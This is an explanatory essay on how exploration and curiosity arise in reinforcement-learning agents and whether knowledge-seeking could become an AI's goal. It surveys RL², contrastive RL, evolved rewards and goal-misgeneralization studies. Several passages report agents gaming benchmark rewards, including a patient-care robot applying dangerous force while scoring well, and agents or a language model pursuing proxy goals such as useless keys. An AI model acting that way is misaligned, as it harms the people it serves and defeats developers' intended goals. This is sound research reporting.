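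Beyond slot-machine problems, an action can also change which choices the agent has later. The 1996 survey reported that nobody had found an equivalent of the Gittins index for such problems. In principle, an agent could treat its own uncertainty as part of the situation and plan ahead through everything it might learn, but the calculation is nearly always too large to carry out.

### Training a network to explore

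Training can find an approximate solution without anyone writing one down. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a neural network as follows:

1. Pick a new problem at random, such as ten slot machines with unknown rates.
2. Let the network play it for a fixed number of rounds. At each step, the network receives its last action and the reward, and it keeps its memory throughout.
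3. Add up the rewards for the whole problem, and use RL to adjust the network's weights to raise the total.
4. Clear the memory and start again with a different problem.

Because the best machine changes with every problem, the weights cannot store which one it is. They can store a procedure for finding it, and a better procedure earns a higher total reward. After training, when the weights are fixed, the network can still use its memory to learn about a new set of machines. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. The rewards in this experiment came only from the machines, with no bonus for trying an unfamiliar one.

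Duan and colleagues compared the network with the human-designed methods. In the table below, "greedy" means always playing the machine with the best record so far, and each figure is the average total payoff over 1,000 problems.

| Problem | Random play | Greedy | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 machines, 10 plays | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 machines, 100 plays | 49.9 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
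| 50 machines, 500 plays | 249.6 | 402.8 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With ten plays there is almost nothing to gain from exploring, and the greedy method does as well as the Gittins index. With 500 plays and 50 machines, it does much worse than the index. The network easily beat the greedy method in that setting but fell short of the Gittins index, which Duan and colleagues computed approximately. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, it performed as well as that method, so the network could represent the better strategy but RL had not found it.

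In small random worlds with ten states and five actions, the network outscored every human-designed method when given ten episodes per world (156.2 points, against 150.2 for the next best). With 100 episodes, it fell behind the best of them. Duan and colleagues think it did well in the short runs because it exploited sooner, since ten episodes are too few to work out how such a world behaves. If so, training had taught it to explore less when there was less to gain from exploring.

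The behaviour is clearest in mazes. The agent had to find a target in an unfamiliar maze, then find it again with the maze and target unchanged. It earned 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for every step. In the best training run, it took an average of 52.4 steps the first time and 39.1 the second. Its second route was no longer than its first in 91.7% of the mazes. In mazes larger than those it had trained on, this fell to 71.4%.

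Occasionally the agent searched the maze again on its second attempt, although it had already found the target. Duan and colleagues think it had forgotten where the target was, though an observer might take this for a love of exploring. Performance varied greatly across other training runs, so these results don't show what RL reliably produces.

In 2023, DeepMind used a similar method on a far larger scale to train its Adaptive Agent. The agent had a memory, trained on a huge variety of tasks in a simulated 3D world and was rewarded for results. Its developers reported that in unfamiliar tasks it tested hypotheses about the rules and then used what it had found.

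### One goal and no reward

A network can learn to explore this way only if it sometimes earns a reward. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) studied four tasks where random actions almost never succeed. In three, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block into a bin or push a peg into a hole. The fourth was a spiral maze. An agent moving at random never succeeded in 75 million steps on any of the robot tasks, or in 40 million steps in the maze.

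Liu and colleagues gave their agent a single observation of the finished task, such as the block lying in the correct bin, and no reward. One network turns a situation and an action into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for a later situation. Training makes the two lists match more closely when the later situation followed the action, and less closely when it came from elsewhere in the data. The policy learns to choose actions whose lists match the list for the goal. Earlier researchers had used this method, contrastive RL, with a range of easy and hard goals. The only change Liu and colleagues made was to have the agent always aim for the hard goal while it gathered experience.

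The researchers expected this to fail. Until an agent has reached the goal, it has no sound basis for estimating which actions lead there, and nothing in the method obviously drives it to explore. But the agents first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts at the box, 9,329 at the bin, 15,895 at the peg and 11,724 at the maze. Before their first success on the robot tasks, they learned to move the arm, then to push the object and then to pick it up. They also did things with no direct use, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over.

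Liu and colleagues compared the method with several others:

- A version of the same method with easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people had considerably lower success rates on all four tasks.
- A method that invents its own intermediate goals made progress only in the maze.
- Soft actor-critic, a standard RL algorithm, rarely reached the goal. This was true with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and even with a detailed reward that people had designed to track progress.

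The agents explored less once they succeeded reliably. The researchers divided the workspace into cells and counted how many the object had visited so far. This count levelled off as the success rate rose, although nobody had programmed a schedule for it. The information-seeking agent in the earlier maze, by contrast, left its reward and kept exploring.

Later work suggests that good exploration is not enough for the longest tasks. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) built on contrastive RL to train a simulated robot to stack up to eight cubes, again without rewards. Neither Pathak's curiosity method nor random network distillation succeeded at this even once in a billion steps. The new method plans intermediate points on the way to the goal, using more of them when the goal is further away, and it did substantially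 worse when the number of points was fixed. Park and colleagues say it remains unclear whether exploration and larger networks alone would be enough for such long tasks.

### The implicit reward

Liu and colleagues admitted that they did not know why their method explored so well. In 2025 some of the same researchers offered an explanation. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, proved that, under a simplifying assumption about the trained networks, the agent acts as if it were earning a reward at every step:

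implicit reward for a state = match between the state's list of numbers and the goal's list

Before training, all the lists are nearly alike, so every place looks like the goal. As the agent gathers data, training has to make the lists of the places it has visited differ from each other. The features those lists share, including their resemblance to the goal, don't help with this. Because the lists have a fixed length, training removes these shared features.

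Suppose three rooms all start with a match of 0.9. The agent searches the first room without finding the goal, and that room's match falls to 0.2. The other two are still at 0.9, so the agent tries one of them next. When it reaches the goal, the match rises for the places on the successful route, because the goal did follow from them, and the agent takes the same route again. The implicit reward favours exploration before the agent has found the goal and exploitation afterwards.

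Bastankhah and colleagues tested this by changing the lists. In a maze with four rooms, they gave a small patch of floor the same list as the goal. The agent visited the patch far more often, and often detoured through it even when it went on to reach the real goal. They also gave every place in one room the opposite of the goal's list. The agent avoided that room during and after training and found other ways to the goal. The researchers suggest that designers could use this to keep an agent out of dangerous places.

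They also built a version without neural networks, which stored a list of 16 numbers for each state in a table, and ran it on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The states the agent visited most had the weakest match with the goal before it solved the puzzle and the strongest match afterwards. When the researchers replaced the lists with a single number for each pair of state and goal, the agent needed roughly 100 times as much experience. The exploration therefore seems to come from compressing many states into short lists, and does not need a large network.

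This mechanism resembles an older algorithm called R-MAX, which assumes that every unfamiliar state gives the highest possible reward until the agent visits it and learns otherwise. In both cases, the agent explores because it is optimistic about reaching a goal.

This optimism also protects against some distractions. Bastankhah and colleagues compared their method with PPO and a random network distillation bonus in three versions of the four-room maze. The first was the original maze, the second had a random signal in one room, like the noisy television, and the third let the agent move in an extra direction that led nowhere useful.

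| Share of states visited | Single-goal contrastive RL | PPO with novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Plain maze | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Random signal in one room | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Extra, useless direction | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Lower numbers are better in the second and third rows, because the extra states did not help the agent reach the goal. The agent with the novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal. The difference in success was smaller. The random signal reduced the success rate by about 8% for the single-goal agent and 11% for the other. The comparison used only one bonus strength.

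### Whether this counts as an intrinsic reward

Bastankhah and colleagues call the match with the goal an "intrinsic reward". But in their method this reward follows from the aim of reaching the goal, so nobody has to add it to a task reward or choose a value for β.

Unlike a novelty bonus, which applies whatever the task, the match with the goal depends entirely on the goal. It works more like a changing guess about where the goal might be. If the agent visits a place and the guess turns out to be wrong, that place stops attracting it. Once the agent finds the goal, it has much less reason to look elsewhere.

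Bastankhah and colleagues gave an agent an imaginary goal that matched no place in the maze. The agent searched everywhere and, once it had ruled out every place, wandered at random. In an earlier test by Liu and colleagues, an agent with an impossible goal seemed to head towards it and get stuck, leaving a good part of the maze unexplored.

Single-goal contrastive RL seems to have no intrinsic reward in the sense that matters for a knowledge drive, but it isn't outcome training either, because nobody scores the result and the method learns from which situations follow which, even in failed attempts. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the agent rewarded only for success was a soft actor-critic agent with a reward of 1 or 0, and it hardly ever succeeded. Their results show that a goal can produce exploration without a novelty bonus, but not that rewarding success alone would be enough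 on tasks that hard.

### Hide-and-seek

An older experiment used a plain reward for winning and made the tasks harder in another way. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite score. Agents also lost points for straying too far outside the play area, but nothing rewarded them for touching an object or trying something new.

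Over hundreds of millions of games, the agents went through six strategies. First, the seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get in, and 10 million games later the hiders were moving the ramps far away and locking them in place. The researchers thought this was the last stage, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the fort. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

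Baker and colleagues compared these agents with others rewarded only for novelty. With a count bonus based on the boxes' positions, the agents moved around and pushed boxes a lot. When the bonus also covered details such as the boxes' rotation and speed, they moved the boxes far less. Random network distillation did slightly better than the count bonus that used the full detail. Novelty rewards worked well only when people had picked out the interesting features beforehand, which competition did not require.

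The results were less impressive when the researchers tested what the agents had learned on five new tasks, including counting hidden objects and building a shelter. Agents trained on hide-and-seek outperformed both untrained agents and agents with a count bonus on three of the tasks, by small margins. They were slightly worse than the count-bonus agents at counting objects, and they learned to build shelters more slowly than agents that started from scratch.

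The hide-and-seek agents probably did not explore the way the agent in Duan's mazes did. Over an enormous number of games, some seekers happened to do something close to box-riding and won, and RL reinforced it. The search took place across training, so an individual agent did not have to investigate anything during a game. In Duan's mazes, the trained agent itself looks for information and then uses it. An AI could carry that kind of exploration from training into its work.

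### When curiosity pays

The writer Gwern, in the essay *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, argues that training produces curiosity only where it helps to earn more reward. He lists several conditions:

- The environment has to contain something new that the agent could not have learned in advance. It must not be so unpredictable that learning is useless.
- The agent must be able to use what it learns to earn more. Plants are never curious, he notes, because they could do little with the knowledge.
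- The agent's life has to be long enough to repay the cost of learning, which is why the young are more curious than the old.
- The agent needs a memory, so that it keeps what it finds out.

Gwern argues that if any one of these conditions is missing, curiosity is no longer useful and stops emerging. The worked example fits his third condition, since the test was worth 1.5 successes when ten tasks remained and nothing when none did. The slot machine results fit it too, since the greedy method matched the best exploring methods when there were only ten plays.

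His main point, though, is that an AI may have easier ways to get the same knowledge. A kitten has to play to learn to hunt because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its head. A robot cat could start with the weights of a skilled one and adjust to its new body in seconds or minutes. Fleets of robots could pool their experience. They could also learn from recordings of people, including videos of people doing foolish things, or train in simulation before operating in the real world.

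Even when a group of agents has to explore, its members need not be curious. Thompson sampling can work this way, with each agent in a large group picking one guess about the world and acting on it without question. Some agents succeed and others fail badly, and the shared model learns from all of them. Gwern compares such agents to "zealous closed-minded fanatics".

He also expects that agents trained to explore as efficiently as possible would look curious to a casual observer, but would not value information for its own sake and would pass up chances to learn that a curious person would take. This assumes ideal training. The network in *RL²* fell short of that ideal by a fair margin on its hardest problem, so a real agent could well explore too much or too little. The essay mostly leaves aside whether a habit of this kind could become a goal.

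### Long research tasks

The agent with ten hours to train a model on photographs meets most of Gwern's conditions. Each set of photographs has its own quirks, such as wrong labels or too few pictures taken at night. What the agent learns in the first hour can help it for the next nine, and it can keep its results in files or in the record of its work so far. Even if the final check is the only source of reward, training should reinforce investigation.

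An agent can also use some substitutes for exploration that take less effort. A language model has been trained on many accounts of how people train models, so it starts with good guesses about the settings. With enough training, any lesson that holds for all jobs will also end up in the weights, so the agent no longer needs to check it. The search agents that already varied their searches before any RL may be an example. Only what differs from one job to the next remains worth investigating. Training on results should therefore produce an agent that examines its data closely but rarely investigates general questions about photographs.

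An agent that has learned well from rewards for results should also test early and then stop. Suppose it has ten hours and can use each one either to attempt a task or to run the test from the example at the start of this section. Running the test improves its results in the first five hours, makes no difference in the sixth and wastes time after that. If an agent was still running tests in the ninth hour, something other than the value of information would have to explain it, perhaps habit or imprecision.

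How far the agent's curiosity extends depends on how long it keeps its memory and how much of its work each reward covers. If developers clear the memory after every job and score each job separately, training discourages the agent from spending time learning things for the next job, because that only lowers its score on the current one. Duan's agent explored a maze on its first attempt to do better on the second, because it kept its memory between attempts and its reward covered both. If developers let a research agent keep notes for months and rewarded it for the progress of a whole project, much broader learning would be worthwhile. Agent-4's work in *AI 2027* is closer to this arrangement, so it is a more likely source of wide-ranging curiosity than training on separate jobs.

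Companies can also run many copies of an agent at once. If each copy earns reward for its own result, it still gains from testing before it commits to an idea. If the copies share a reward, they may do better to divide up the possibilities, with each copy following one idea to the end. The group would then learn a lot, even though hardly any of the copies ran a test.

An agent rewarded only for results cannot learn to explore unless some of its attempts succeed. Easier problems and partial scores help, but they also determine what kind of investigation the agent learns. An agent trained on problems with known answers gains most from learning to work out which answer will be marked correct.

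## When selection for results favours a built-in reward for curiosity

Outcome training changes an agent's behaviour directly, but selection for results can also act on the reward that the agent learns from. Evolution probably worked this way. An animal can't learn how to live by waiting to see how many grandchildren it has, but it can learn from the taste of sugar or the pain of a burn, and natural selection favoured animals whose likes and dislikes led to more grandchildren. If a similar process chose the rewards for AI agents, it might choose a reward for curiosity even if nobody asked for one.

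### An outer score and an inner reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a search problem. They distinguish fitness, which scores an agent's whole life, from reward, which the agent learns from at every step. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the most fitness:

optimal reward function = the r that maximizes the average, over many worlds, of fitness(a life spent learning from r)

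The search for it works like this:

1. Pick a candidate reward function.
2. Put a new agent that knows nothing into a randomly chosen world, and let it learn from that reward function for its whole life.
3. Work out the agent's fitness.
4. Repeat in many worlds and average the results.
5. Once every candidate has had its turn, keep the one with the highest average.

Some candidates give reward only for what raises fitness. Because these are in the list, the winner can't do worse on average than they do. The researchers wanted to know whether any other candidate would do better.

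### Two boxes and a hungry agent

Their best-known experiment takes place on a 6-by-6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. Two corners contain boxes, whose positions vary from world to world but stay fixed for an agent's life. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat. When the agent opens a box, the box is half-open for one step, and the food inside escapes unless the agent eats it on the next move. At each step, an open box has a 10% chance of closing, after which it contains food again. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats.

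The agent used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the future reward each action will bring in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a reward to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes, regardless of where the agent was. In one version, the boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes held food only in the second half.

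Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, list the winning rewards:

| Situation | Food throughout life | Food in the second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
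| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both winning reward functions reward the agent for opening boxes. When there was always food, the agent earned 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box, whether or not it then ate. When food came late, it lost 0.01 instead of 0.05 for opening one. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best way to behave in this world, so the smaller loss works like a bonus of 0.04.

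These rewards led to more meals than any reward for eating alone. In the version where no food appeared during the first half, the winning agent used that time to learn to reach and open the boxes, and it ate at nearly its full rate as soon as food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating still had to find out that boxes were worth opening. The winning reward was also larger for eating while both boxes were open, so the agent ran back and forth between them. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box usually takes fewer. An agent rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box.

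If a new agent at a full box picks among its six actions at random, it has only a one in 36 chance of opening the box and then eating with its next two actions. A reward for opening the box lets it learn from the first of those steps. Boxes contained food in every world, so the search could build that fact into the reward, but their positions varied, so each agent had to learn them for itself.

This is closer to a taste for opening boxes than to curiosity, because the reward for opening a box is the same the thousandth time as the first. The search couldn't have chosen a reward for novelty, since the candidate rewards depended only on hunger and the boxes.

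The strength of the reward also matters. In another experiment from 2009, the agent had to drink before it could eat, but drinking added nothing to its fitness. Every reward function that beat the best reward for eating alone also penalized thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much longer but left it too little time to eat. In the experiment with boxes, some reward functions kept both boxes open more often than the winner did but led to fewer meals. Selection for results therefore favours a side interest only up to the strength that improves results, at least in the worlds where selection takes place.

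### Rewards that make up for limits

A reward closer to curiosity performed best in a later experiment by Singh and colleagues. The world had three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. Whenever the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent couldn't see a worm until it reached it, and its plans took no account of which corridors it had just checked. After finding food in a place, it kept expecting food there.

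The candidates combined a reward for eating with a bonus for any action that the agent hadn't taken recently in its current position:

recency bonus = 1 − 1 / (steps since it last took that action there)

The bonus is 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred. In the best-performing combination, it had nearly seven times the weight of eating. Over 10,000 steps, agents with this reward ate an average of 409 worms, compared with about 60 for agents that moved at random and about one for agents rewarded only for eating, which usually got stuck. A count bonus fades as places become familiar, but this one recovers when the agent stays away for a while, so the agent never stops exploring. Potential-based shaping couldn't have produced this behaviour, because it leaves the best plan unchanged and the agent's faulty plan was the problem.

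Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that such rewards compensate for an agent's limits. They tested this with the same corridors, but let the agent see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. When it planned fewer than eight steps ahead, the recency bonus helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning would have. Planning eight steps ahead was enough to reach any worm, so from that point on the reward for eating was optimal.

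Next they hid the worm again and added an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal. The forgetful agent with the recency bonus ate about 65% as many worms as the agent with memory. The agent with memory got no reward for looking, but it still went looking because it might find a worm.

An agent's limits don't always favour curiosity. In another world, the direct route to the food ran through a dark room of two squares that the agent couldn't tell apart. An agent rewarded only for eating kept going in and coming out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The winning reward strongly penalized places where the agent's predictions kept failing and gave a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. With this reward, the agent took the long way round and ate about six times as many worms. Selection for results thus produced nearly the opposite of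 the reward used for Pathak's curious agents, which earned a bonus for prediction errors.

A short life also limits what an agent can learn. Given enough time in an unchanging world, the agent in the boxes experiment could have learned the best behaviour from only the reward for eating. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) state that searching for a reward is most useful when lives are short, when worlds vary or when worlds change.

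Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. They haven't proved this, but the planning experiment is consistent with it. If they are right, selection for results favours a built-in drive less as agents get better at planning and remembering. A novelty reward left over from an earlier stage could even start to worsen results, because a more capable agent would also be better at finding novelty. But whether an agent is limited depends on its task. Eight steps of planning were plenty in the corridors but would be very few in a research project.

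### Searching without a list

In the corridor experiment, curiosity was one of only two available ingredients, and the researchers had included it because they expected it to help. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) gave the search much more freedom. Its reward function was a neural network that took the agent's whole history so far as input and produced a reward at each step. Each agent started with a random policy and learned only from these rewards. The outer loop then calculated how a small change in the rewards would have changed what the agent learned, and used this to adjust the network. Its aim was to increase the task reward the agent collected over its whole life, which lasted 200 attempts in the simplest world.

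The agent had to find an invisible goal in a set of empty rooms, and the goal stayed in the same place for the agent's whole lifetime. The network came to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and after that it rewarded only going to the goal. Agents learned faster with this reward than with a count bonus, which kept rewarding exploration after the goal had been found.

Another world had three objects whose values changed from one life to the next. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led the agent to A and C during the first few attempts and then repeatedly to the better of the two. It always discouraged B. The agent didn't know B's exact value, but B could never be worth more than C, so finding out would have been useless. The learned reward therefore reflected the value of information, although nobody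 had programmed that in.

Zheng and colleagues swapped the values of A and C every 250 attempts. A few attempts before each swap, the reward network began to penalize the agent's current habit, which made the agent ready to change.

These are small grid worlds, but they give the best evidence in this line of research that selection for results can produce a reward for curiosity. The resulting curiosity is very restrained and stops once the answer no longer matters.

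In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020), Alet, Schneider and colleagues searched through short programs instead. Each program combined up to seven building blocks, such as a neural network or a memory of recent screens, to compute a curiosity bonus. The researchers used 13 days of computing on graphics processors to try about half of the roughly 52,000 valid programs, with a model predicting which ones were promising. They scored each program by how many different squares an agent visited in a simple room.

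The best program had only five parts, and 13 of the top 16 were variants of it. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the screen that follows the action. The network then predicts the same action from the screen before it, and the bonus is the difference between the two predictions. Alet and colleagues believe nobody had proposed this program before, perhaps because it seemed too simple to work.

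They then tested the best programs on two simulated robots, Ant and Hopper, and this time scored them on the task itself. The ranges below show one standard deviation around the mean score.

| Source of the curiosity bonus | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| A constant or random noise | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
| Programs from the search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Published methods designed by people | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

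Since the search scored programs on exploration, it can't show that selection for results leads to curiosity, but the robot results suggest that a search based on task scores would have kept these programs. Alet and colleagues also searched for the best way to combine curiosity with the task reward, this time scoring candidates on their results in a game about landing a spacecraft. The winning method starts with almost pure curiosity and shifts steadily until nearly all the reward comes from the task at the end of the agent's life.

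### Language models that write rewards

Language models now run the outer loop in some robotics research. A language model writes several reward functions as code, a training program trains a robot policy on each, and the language model revises the best one. In one round with a system called Eureka, eight reward functions for pressing a button led to success rates from 0% to 89%. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems and traces them back to the problem that Singh and colleagues defined.

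The method has spread to other problems. *EvoNav* (2026) applies it to robot navigation, and *R²E* (2026) gives language models different roles in the search. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches for new learning rules instead of new rewards.

These systems mostly write rewards for specific parts of a task, such as reaching for the button, rather than general rewards for novelty. In the comparison, most rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. The study did find a problem that would also matter for curiosity, which is that the search optimizes only what the benchmark measures. Two of the researchers rated how natural the policies looked. On a set of tasks for humanlike robots, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and all nine looked unnatural. In a simulation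 of patient care, a robot that scored well at scratching an itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. If a search of this kind found that a strong curiosity bonus raised scores, it would keep the bonus regardless of its other effects on the agent.

### Curiosity in animals

The usual evolutionary argument is that curious animals learned things that later helped them survive and reproduce. Singh and colleagues (2010) review some of the evidence that curiosity is built in. Under certain conditions, hungry rats prefer exploring a new space to eating, and they will cross an electrified floor to do it. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window.

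Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Exploring also keeps its appeal without any other reward, whereas a learned reward loses its appeal unless it keeps leading to the original reward. Both points count against a reply Clark Hull's followers could make, that animals learn to like exploring because it has led them to food.

The experiments with artificial agents can't show what happened in evolution, but they show that a score based only on food is enough to select for other interests. They also help to explain why evolution didn't just give animals a wish for descendants. Singh and colleagues quote two economists, Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that such a wish would work best for a creature that fully understood how the world works, and that less knowledgeable creatures do better if they also want food and sex. On this view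 there is no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, since eating also only tends to lead to descendants, though it is less far removed from them than curiosity is.

In the boxes experiment, people still did the selecting. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) is closer to biology because its simulated agents inherit a reward function from a parent and reproduce or die according to their age and energy. It studies rewards for food and movement, but not for curiosity.

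### Whether the argument applies to language models

In the boxes experiment, each generation passed on only a reward function to the next, and every agent had to learn its behaviour from scratch. Animals are in a similar position, but a language model, like Gwern's robot cat, starts each round of training with the weights from the previous round. If training can make the model open boxes directly, it doesn't need an internal reward for opening them.

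Zheng and colleagues compared passing on a reward with passing on a whole trained policy, for which they used the RL² method that Duan and colleagues had applied to mazes. Passing on the policy worked better, as long as the new tasks resembled the old ones. The evolutionary argument for curiosity is therefore much weaker for language models than for animals, but an outer loop and an inner learner could still occur together in two ways.

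One way selection could favour a built-in reward for curiosity is through the developers, who try out training bonuses and keep those that raise scores. Their selection is the outer loop, and the bonus is the inner reward. Researchers already do this with language models. Their novelty bonuses have helped in some kinds of training and not in others, so developers who followed the scores would keep only some of them. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does this kind of research itself. Language models can already run the outer loop in systems that automate reward design, but those systems design rewards for robots. A bonus in the training program would also still have to leave a lasting drive in the model.

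The other way is through learning on the job, since a language model can change what it does in response to the text in its context window, which holds its recent work and the results. Its weights determine how it learns from that text, and outcome training shapes the weights. Zheng and colleagues note that their method amounts to a special case of RL² in which the weights are divided into a policy and a reward. A network trained only on results could therefore, in principle, develop an internal signal that works like a reward for finding things out. It need not, because the RL² network managed the same tasks without a separate reward. The evidence comes from small networks in grid worlds, and their performance doesn't show whether they contained such a signal.

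One of Zheng's tests suggests a way to look for such a reward in a language model. The researchers reversed the agent's controls, swapping left with right and up with down. New agents could still learn from the old reward function, because it rewarded where they went and not which buttons they pressed, but the policies that had been passed on did badly. If a language model has something like an internal reward for knowledge, it should find other ways to investigate when its usual tools stop working, while a model with only a habit would probably keep trying the old ones. But a model that wanted the knowledge only to finish its task would also look for other ways.

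## Whether a useful habit of seeking knowledge becomes a goal

An agent trained on results can learn to investigate, and selection for results can also favour a built-in reward for investigating. Neither finding shows whether the agent comes to value what it learns. In Kokotajlo's story about the helpful assistant, training removes the reasoning that connected information to helpfulness, but the assistant keeps seeking information. Nobody has observed this in a large system, but researchers have produced something like it in small ones, where the agents sought keys rather than knowledge.

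### What a reward reinforces

PPO and GRPO, the algorithms behind many of the experiments described so far, are policy-gradient methods. After an attempt, the basic form of the method changes the network's weights as follows:

change in weights = learning rate × (score − average score) × sum over the actions taken of [the direction that makes that action more likely]

Suppose the agent that trains models on photographs averages 85%, and one attempt reaches 92%. The attempt gets a single score at the end, so the update gives every action in it the same credit. It makes the trial runs a little more likely, but also the ten minutes the agent spent reading about the history of cameras. Over many attempts, the reading appears about as often in poor attempts as in good ones, so the increases and decreases in its likelihood roughly cancel. Trial runs appear more often in good attempts, so they keep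 becoming more likely.

The formula doesn't refer to the agent's reasons. One agent might run trials to get a better model, another because it has an urge to run them, and a third because it values knowledge for its own sake. All three act alike on a job with unknown settings, so they earn the same scores and receive the same updates. Training can favour one motive over another only if it includes jobs on which the agents would act differently. Otherwise, what the network learns depends on which motive is easiest to pick up, given its existing weights.

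### Keys, chests and coins

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents that learned to play simple video games from the screen. In one game, the agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

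During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

This experiment often comes up in arguments about knowledge because keys matter to the agent the way information matters to an agent doing research. But it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Langosco and colleagues show that average reward was much lower when keys were plentiful, but they don't give the share of games in which the agent took every key. Their networks had no memory and reacted only to the current screen, so the behaviour looks more like a tendency to go where keys are than a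 plan to own them. The agent's attempts to grab the pictures also suggest this.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the same game and explains why the training levels were so uninformative. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for themselves collects them slightly too early but still opens chests, so it earns nearly the same reward as an agent that only wants chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it usually makes long detours and opens the chests late. Only levels of the second kind give the training algorithm evidence of a problem.

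A few such levels can be enough. In another of Langosco's games, CoinRun, the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, and in training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. New agents trained with randomly placed coins in just 2% of levels ignored the coin much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and describes an agent that saw coins only in the last 20% of each level during training but then found them anywhere. The habit was harder to remove in the maze with cheese, which Kokotajlo cites. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the top-right corner, and the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

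When the rewards fit more than one goal, it can be hard to predict which one an agent will learn. Langosco's team trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to pursue the colour rather than the shape, though the rewards had not favoured either.

The answer may differ between parts of a single agent. PPO trains a policy alongside a value function, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the value function gave high estimates near the wall at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made that wall passable. If the policy had followed the value function's estimates, the agent would have stopped at the wall, but in all 114 cases it ran through and kept going right. An agent could thus have a habit of investigating that its own value estimates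 do not support, or value estimates that favor investigating without the habit.

Langosco and colleagues also suggest a way to test whether behaviour has a goal. They compare two explanations of a path through a grid, that an agent was heading for some square or that a "device" with no destination was reacting to the type of cell in front of it. For a path that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a 99.99% probability that an agent was responsible. For a path that wandered at random before falling into the old route, it gave about 7%. The researchers generated these paths themselves, so the results test the method but provide little evidence about trained networks. The method also needs a complete list of possible goals, which is easy to make when the goals are squares on a grid, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

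### Language models and useless keys

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test similar to the keys-and-chests game, run on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a small grid and an explanation of what keys and doors do, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time.

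The researchers then removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Fewer than 3% of its moves were wasteful, but three quarters of those went towards the key. On a third kind of map, two equally short routes led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs.

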